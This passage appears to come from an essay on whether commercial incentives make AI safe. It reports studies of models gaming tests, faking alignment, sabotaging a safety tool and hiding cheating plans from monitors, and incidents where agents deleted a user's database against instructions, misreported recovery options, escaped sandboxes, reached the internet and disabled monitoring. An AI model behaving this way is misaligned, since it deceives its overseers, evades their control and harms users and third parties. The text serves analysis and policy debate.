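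The market rewarded Waymo's caution, but largely because permits, compulsory crash reports and the courts made it bad for business to endanger others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where competition has worked against safety. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, which critics blame for many social ills. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a particular vehicle, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm a social media feed causes. Society has also had more than a century to develop road safety standards, and in the car's early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

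Self-driving cars cause both kinds of harm. The taxi that dragged the woman in San Francisco is known, but the city cannot say how much the stalled Waymos slowed its emergency services during the blackout. It knows the total number of long stops only because Waymo disclosed it voluntarily. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for the detailed reports, so the city can't see where the cars stopped or for how long. SFMTA has asked state regulators to reject such claims and to require emergency planning with local agencies. In its experience, companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit decision.

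## Language models that cheat on their tasks

Just as a robotaxi passenger can't judge a company's safety from a few rides, someone who buys a program written by a language model may not discover its faults by running it a few times. Suppose a shop wants a program that takes 10 per cent off every order above 100 dollars. It supplies two tests: an order of 120 should cost 108, and an order of 80 should still cost 80. The model could write a program that applies the discount rule, or one that returns 108 when the order is exactly 120 and charges the full price otherwise. Both pass the tests, but the second charges 200 dollars for an order of 200, which should cost 180.

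Language models that cheat on their tasks are reward hacking, the same fault that made a falling humanoid drive its straight arms into the ground. Developers train models to write programs by reinforcement learning and often reward them when the tests pass, so a trick that gets past the tests receives the same reward as a correct solution. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes three tricks that involve no attempt at the problem. A program can exit with a success signal before the tests run, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or alter the test report so that failures appear as passes.

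Customers don't want to pay for such programs, so developers have a commercial reason to stop the cheating. Whether stopping it also protects other people depends on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, and on how its developers respond.

### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They began with a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. They gave it information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. Once it had learned to cheat, they tested how it behaved in other situations.

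The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct. Nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive. A forum post quoting Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, adds that the model reasoned about faking good behaviour in 50 per cent of its answers, even to questions as simple as what its goals were.

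Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct. It matters for third parties because a criminal may be completely satisfied with a model that helps him commit a crime.

Other teams have reproduced the cheating more reliably than the misconduct. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained four models that anyone can download. In one of the worst runs, a small model, Olmo 7B, framed an innocent colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test, but its average rate of misconduct over six tests was 12.8 per cent. The average was lower in other runs.

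In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating led to almost no wider misconduct. They trained two open models on more varied tasks and let them discover the cheats. One model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. Yet Anthropic's tests for wider misconduct found almost none in either model, except on one test that one of them had also sometimes failed before this training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, but they concede that their training may have been too weak.

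The clearest outside support comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), in which Jose and Stastny trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in the runs where it never learned to. Cheating can therefore lead to worse behaviour, but how often it does depends on the model and its training.

### Which remedy would a business choose?

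The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes. When Jose and Stastny patched their tests so that the known cheats no longer worked, the model did not learn to cheat or to misbehave more widely. This is a good example of shared protection, because the same fix gives customers working code and protects everyone else from the wider misbehavior that cheating might have caused.

Developers can fix only the loopholes they find. The Decoder reports that blocking every one is technically difficult, and Anthropic warned in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in training is getting harder. The loopholes that remain are probably those that neither the developer's tests nor customers detect. Customers don't complain about cheating they haven't noticed, so developers are under the least commercial pressure to fix the cheating that is hardest to detect.

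Penalising the signs of cheating can make cheating harder to detect. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), a monitor could detect a model's plans to cheat by reading its written reasoning. After the researchers made the monitor's judgement part of the reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their plans.

Anthropic also tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, after which the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. A company that sells a chatbot might be satisfied with this result, since its customers would no longer see the misconduct in their conversations. But anyone harmed by the model's programming would be no safer, and the company itself could miss the problem because the conversations looked good. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic got a better result when the training covered a wide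 range of situations. That requires developers to think of the situations beforehand, much as a designer has to think of the victims before writing a cost function.

Anthropic's most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. In one version of the instruction, the researchers wrote, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", and explained that this would help the developers understand their tests. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell to the level of a model that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic compares this to a party game in which players have to lie. Nobody concludes that a friend who lies during the game is dishonest. Similarly, a model that cheats with permission may not associate cheating with deceit and sabotage.

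A strict ban had the opposite effect. Models told not to cheat learned to cheat about as often, since cheating still earned the reward, and they became far more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov saw no such effect in their models, even with harsher warnings. Jose and Stastny confirmed that permission to cheat prevents the spread, but report that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from it. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, it can be hard to predict which wording will work, and longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

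Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged, but this did not reduce its misconduct when it later learned to cheat. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misconduct scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

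A firm that cared only about customer satisfaction would close the loopholes its customers noticed and use human feedback to improve the conversations. It might also forbid cheating in the training instructions, though this made Anthropic's model worse. It would have little reason to permit cheating, because the model would still cheat, and Anthropic found that its model learned to cheat more when the permission was most explicit. A milder instruction, that "your task is just to make the grading script pass", prevented the wider misconduct as well as the most explicit one did.

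Anthropic now gives Claude permission to cheat during training, as a safeguard in case some cheating goes undetected. Sabotage could hurt customers too, so a far-sighted firm might pay for this protection. But it would first have to know about the danger, which Anthropic discovered by deliberately teaching a model to cheat and then testing it for lies and sabotage. Customer complaints about faulty code would not have revealed the connection between cheating and these other behaviors.

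### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which plan and carry out work with little supervision, and let agents build on one another's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. He ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, fixing the methods and predictions in advance.

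Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, an agent could also read a record of its teammates' programs, usually labelled with whether an automatic check had accepted them. The table gives results for the model Vaid used most, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

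| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest programs | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

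A model that almost always followed the rule when working alone therefore broke it almost every time after a teammate had got away with cheating. One explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission to cheat. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although nobody had shown them a cheat. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team with an empty record and no statement about acceptance. The other explanation is that a teammate's program shows agents how to pass a test that every honest attempt fails, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Both effects probably contribute.

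Permission to cheat reduced other kinds of misconduct in Anthropic's study, without preventing the cheating itself, but increased cheating in Vaid's. The results are compatible because Anthropic gave permission during training, while Vaid tested agents that had finished training and measured only whether they cheated. A developer can't assume that an instruction that is useful in training will also be safe in use.

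Cheating sometimes carried over to a new task. In one experiment, Vaid gave agents a second problem with no teammates' work to read. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no teammates' work. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39 per cent against 32 per cent.

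Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 when one agent gave a warning and 2 when two agents did.

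A company might well accept code automatically when it passes the tests, since this makes a large team of agents cheap to run. In Vaid's experiments, automatic acceptance turned one violation into many. He recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the others before it is accepted. Companies that discover the problem have a reason to follow this advice, because buyers of the code would benefit as much as anyone.

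Not every model was susceptible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may reflect its training, but models can rank differently on different tasks. In work that Vaid discusses, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Ranking models by capability and by safety

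If useful models tend to be safe, models that score high on general ability should also score high on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that all had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results on which the models differ most. This one number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between the models, and it became each model's capability score. For every safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

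correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and reversed rankings give −100 per cent.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
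|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves well in text-based adventure games | −50% |
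| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The benchmarks at the top of the table therefore largely measured ordinary ability. Ren and colleagues found this for about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They call it safetywashing when a developer presents a gain in ability as progress on safety.

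The more capable models knew more about right and wrong but did not behave better. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents likewise could estimate a partner's hunger and still let the partner starve. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they advise checking each benchmark instead of assuming this distinction holds.

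The result for weapons follows partly from the design of the test, which counts knowledge as a danger. But the conflict is real, because a model that knows more biology is both a better tutor for a student and a better assistant for someone planning an attack. The safeguards that would stop the attacker don't help the student, who may find them annoying.

These correlations compare finished models that were each trained differently, so they can't show what improving capability alone would do. A company might give its most capable models extra safety training, which would make capability look safer than it is. Weak models can also appear safe because they fail at harmful tasks.

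### What newer models show

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for models that act as agents. They first tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of 60 per cent with success at simulated retail customer-service tasks, the sort of ability a business would pay for.

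The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional office scenarios was −44 per cent among 21 models. It was −16 per cent after 19 more models were added, and 7 per cent among the added models alone. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 8 to 34 per cent in the larger sample. Either change could be due to chance. The newer evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that more capable models reliably behave better, though it doesn't establish that they behave worse.

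The developer seemed to matter more. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on which company made them, and within a single company the link between capability and safety averaged close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, also found a correlation of only about 10 per cent between safety and users' quality ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the best-rated and the most dangerous models, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was highly rated and behaved much more safely than most of the models rated above it. Vaid's tests of 2026 models fit this pattern, since accepted cheats influenced every OpenAI model he tested but had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5.

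Safety benchmarks can also reward the wrong thing, just as training does. One that Wang and colleagues examined, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Of the 571 records, 52.7 per cent are unsafe. The benchmark's main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches them all and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, which earns a score of 0.69:

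2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five real models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails still gets credit for safety. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of 18 models but was among the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. A company that chose its model by this score might get one that is safe only because it is incompetent, and would lose that protection with the next upgrade.

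### What human feedback rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the strongest case for the view that commercial work on language models has made them safer. It turned programs that continued a text into assistants that answer questions, and developers can use the same human ratings to reward a model for being polite, admitting uncertainty or declining to help with a crime. Safe RLHF made a model both more helpful and less harmful. On this view, one method produced both usefulness and consideration for others, and companies could afford to develop it because customers wanted the result.

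However, the people who rate the answers can consider third parties instead of judging as customers, if someone asks them to. If they rate only how much they like an answer, the model may learn to please them. In a review of earlier work, Vaid attributes models' tendency to agree with their users partly to training on human preferences. Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation for sycophancy, which suggests that greater ability may not fix it.

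Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique at OpenAI, is now one of the most prominent people giving such warnings. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both consider training on human feedback a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that left its test environment and then invented a second user to persuade a human to accept its malicious code.

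Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. In Wells (2026), *Driverless*, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is his personal judgement, and the experiments on cheating can't confirm a number. They do support the mechanism he describes, since Anthropic's model learned to behave well in the kind of conversations people rated but still misbehaved in other settings.

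Models that cheated equally often, for the same reward, turned out very differently depending on whether their instructions presented cheating as forbidden or allowed. A developer may therefore be able to influence what a model learns from an imperfect reward, even without finding every flaw in it.

Christiano accepts part of the commercial argument. In the introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Customers want both. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. Developers would then depend on those systems for honest safety research, the task that Anthropic's cheating model sabotaged.

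## Software agents and the limits placed on them

An agent working on a real computer can do more damage than a model that writes bad code to cheat on a programming test, because it can also delete files, install programs and connect to strangers' machines. Developers can make such an agent usable with ordinary safeguards. They can require it to ask its user for permission before a risky step, and run it in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which servers it can reach. Backups let the owner undo a mistake, and a separate copy of the data lets the agent practise without access to the live data.

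### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin spent 12 days building software with an agent from Replit, a service that writes programs from a customer's descriptions. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his company's live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he could not restore the data by rolling the system back. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

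Lemkin's ban on changes was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, and nothing in the system enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically. It also improved the rollback function and worked on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but cannot change the code. NDTV reports that Masad offered Lemkin a refund, promised an investigation and pointed out that customers could already restore a backup with one click. Lemkin's agent, however, had told him that restoring the backup wouldn't work.

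Market pressure worked in this case because the victim was a paying customer who noticed the harm at once and had an audience. But the changes mainly protect the customer. A backup can restore a deleted list of clients, but it cannot retrieve a list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. The clients would probably never notice a deletion that the company reversed the same day, while a leak could hurt them for years.

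### Fewer questions and firmer limits

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can only read files by default, and it asks before it changes one or runs most commands. These prompts keep a person in charge only if that person reads them, and a developer who has to click "approve" all day may stop doing so. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, calls this approval fatigue and presents a sandbox as the remedy.

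The sandbox uses operating system features to enforce two limits on the agent and any program it starts. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it can connect only to approved servers, through a separate program that runs outside the sandbox. Within these limits, the agent works without asking for permission. If it tries to exceed them, the user gets a notice and decides whether to allow it.

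Anthropic was particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Protecting against this requires both boundaries, because without network limits the agent could send out the user's secret login keys, and without file limits it could break out of the sandbox and give itself network access.

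In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Suppose a developer without the sandbox gets 100 prompts a day, has the patience to read 20 of them properly, and approves the other 80 without reading them. The same cut would leave 16 prompts, and the developer could read them all.

The same safeguard therefore made the agent both more useful and safer for its user. Its limits let it do more on its own, whereas the delivery robot's two limits made it refuse 40 per cent of its deliveries. However, Anthropic's figure measures interruptions, not accidents, and the agent can still ruin everything in its working folder. A sandbox also would not have protected Lemkin's data if he had approved a connection to the live database.

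Anthropic describes the benefits of these limits mostly as protection for the user against stolen keys, leaked files and malware. The limits also give outsiders some protection, because a hijacked agent that can reach only a few servers cannot attack the rest of the internet. The 2019 commenter's limit on a program's outgoing traffic works in a similar way. However, users can change which servers the agent can reach. Anthropic's documentation helps customers choose the kind of isolation that suits their own threat model (the dangers they want protection from), and customers have little reason to include dangers to strangers.

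InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was arguing that agents need fixed limits on files, networks and the programs they run, because neither prompts nor the model's training is enough alone. The company had revised its sandboxes after failures, some of which happened over connections that the rules allowed. This is good evidence that a team learns about safeguards by building them, and much of what Anthropic learned would apply to a sandbox meant to protect outsiders.

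### When the user is the attacker

All of these safeguards assume that the user wants to prevent the damage. The table shows what becomes of them when that assumption fails.

| Safeguard | The agent makes a mistake | The user is attacking someone |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | The user can refuse, if they are still reading | The attacker approves the step |
| Sandbox | The damage stays within the chosen folder and servers | The attacker puts the victim's server on the approved list |
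| Backups | The owner can restore lost data | The attacker's own files are safe |
| Separate test data | The live data stay out of reach | The attacker can rehearse without risk |

In the right-hand column, the safeguards work as designed but protect the attacker, because a criminal, like any other user, needs an agent that doesn't wreck its own workspace.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attacks on organisations in several sectors by people using agent software originally designed for red teaming, in which a company hires friendly hackers to test its defences. In this case, skill in protecting systems helped the people attacking them. The attackers combined the software with cheap models that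 anyone can download, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. A forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. But the NCSC thought the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities and exploited no new kinds of weakness. It believes ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and the current tools are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. It cautions that future tools may be stealthier.

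That advice is sensible, but it leaves victims to protect themselves. When someone uses a downloadable model to break into a hospital, the hospital pays for both the better defences and the damage, while the model's developer loses nothing. This is an externality, and making agents more reliable for their users does not reduce it.

Companies that run models on their own computers can do more to prevent misuse, because they see the requests. OpenAI uses automatic classifiers to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. After release, it searches for dangerous users by combining information from several accounts, and it reserves some of its strongest cybersecurity abilities for defenders it has vetted. It uses the same searches to find people copying its models without permission, so they protect its business as well as the public. But OpenAI had to add these safeguards separately,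 because they weren't part of what made the agent useful, and none of them apply to a model that runs on an attacker's own machine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known incident of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

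The isolation was meant to keep the test inside the test environment, protecting both OpenAI's other computers and everyone else on the internet. When it failed, both OpenAI and outsiders were harmed. OpenAI did not make the isolation strong enough even though its own systems were at risk. It had also removed one safeguard and relied on another to replace it, much as Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and relied on a human operator.

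*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. This shows a weakness in relying on customers and regulators to keep unsafe products off the market, because that check applies only when a company wants to sell something. The harm here came from a system with no customers, during a test of how dangerous such systems are.

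OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, a day after one of its internal services broke down, and announced it on 21 July. It later called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Pauses and offline training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It was also tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

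A month later, on 20 September, an agent got out again during a training task that involved searching for information. It gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the agent ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

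By 23 October, OpenAI had decided to end internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the decision to a series of incidents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. During research, three barriers surround the model: a sandbox that restricts its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through these barriers. The company also monitors everything its frontier models produce during research, because it concluded from the July break-in that isolation alone could not contain a highly capable model.

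Claude Code's sandbox has similar parts. Staff who use OpenAI's own programming agent also normally have to use an automatic reviewer, which sends potentially risky actions back to them. This is a more selective version of the permission prompt. To that extent, methods that make agents usable on a customer's computer also protect outsiders. But training staff to expect a breakout and hiring the strongest available attacker to attempt one are part of the security mindset that Pace thought ordinary engineering would not supply.

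### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI also built a central halt system for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system operates in the machinery that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to put a stop function in each program.

The 2.5 hours and the 35 seconds measure different things, so the change is not a 250-fold improvement. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the agent. In September, more than two hours passed between the moment a person began checking and the moment the agent stopped, and a faster switch does not help people decide sooner. OpenAI therefore now stops a job automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. If detection again took 15 minutes, the agent would be online for a little under 16 minutes, which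 is far less than 2.5 hours but still long enough for a fast agent to do harm.

The models also stop if the halt system itself fails. A research model can normally stop without endangering anyone, unlike a nuclear plant's emergency generator. When OpenAI halts a training job unnecessarily, it alone bears the loss of computing time, but a breakout would also harm others. The company may therefore be tempted to make the alarms less sensitive, as a factory owner might with a collision detector.

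OpenAI also lifts the ban on internet access before it releases a model. Its employees use the new model for real work, and the model has access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour beforehand and continues to monitor it, but removes the strongest barrier because an agent that can never go online is of limited use to most customers.

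### Written arguments and a lawsuit

In September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, or written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

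A safety case could correct one weakness of learning from accidents, because whoever writes it has to explain in advance why the isolation will hold. Whether it protects outsiders depends on who can reject it. If the company that wants to continue training also judges the argument, Guest and colleagues' "dangerous valley" remains, where a risk may be worth taking for the developer but too high for everyone else. OpenAI has an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board to oversee such decisions, but neither is the outside licensing authority that Guest and colleagues had in mind.

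On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He argues that the danger to the public is a "public nuisance" under state law. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. If he succeeds, OpenAI would have to pay for some of the risk that fell on others.

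*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", and Bonta described it as one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July. That defence has some merit as a matter of fairness, but third parties would be no safer if every laboratory had the same problem.

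Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to learn what has gone wrong. Its policy is to investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it did damage, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the internal advisory group settles disagreements. Bonta claims that the extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough. San Francisco's transport agency had a similar complaint about Waymo's stalled cars.

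### The 2019 prediction

A LessWrong reader expected developers to impose limits only after an AI had damaged infrastructure, and could imagine a developer "removing internet access, after mishaps like that". But the reader thought this would eventually fail, because a sufficiently intelligent system could hack or talk its way past safeguards that had worked before.

Seven years later, the first half had nearly come true. The second half came true in part, and earlier than the reader expected. OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be offline during the July test, so the isolation failed before the company made it stricter, and a version of it failed again in September. The reader did not consider that a developer might plan for the barrier to fail and add monitoring and a fast way to stop the agents if it does. Those may fail too. Boone writes that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported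 in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

The original commenter could still claim some support from this history. OpenAI used its experience with sandboxes, monitoring and permissions to rebuild its defences within months. In July it began responding after a service had broken down. In September software caught the agent within 15 minutes, and the agent had done nothing worse, as far as OpenAI reported, than question a chatbot. A company with no practice in building safeguards would probably have taken much longer.

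The order of events supports the sceptic, however. The argument was that developers would know how to protect others by the time their systems could endanger anyone. OpenAI knew a great deal about containing software and had a direct interest in protecting its own network, yet it extended its monitoring, took frontier training offline and began to ask for safety cases only after its agents had broken into another company. It also now asks governments to require developers to secure their systems, which suggests it does not expect commercial motives to be enough. Most of the new safeguards took less than five months to introduce, so before July OpenAI probably lacked the incentive to build them more than the skill.
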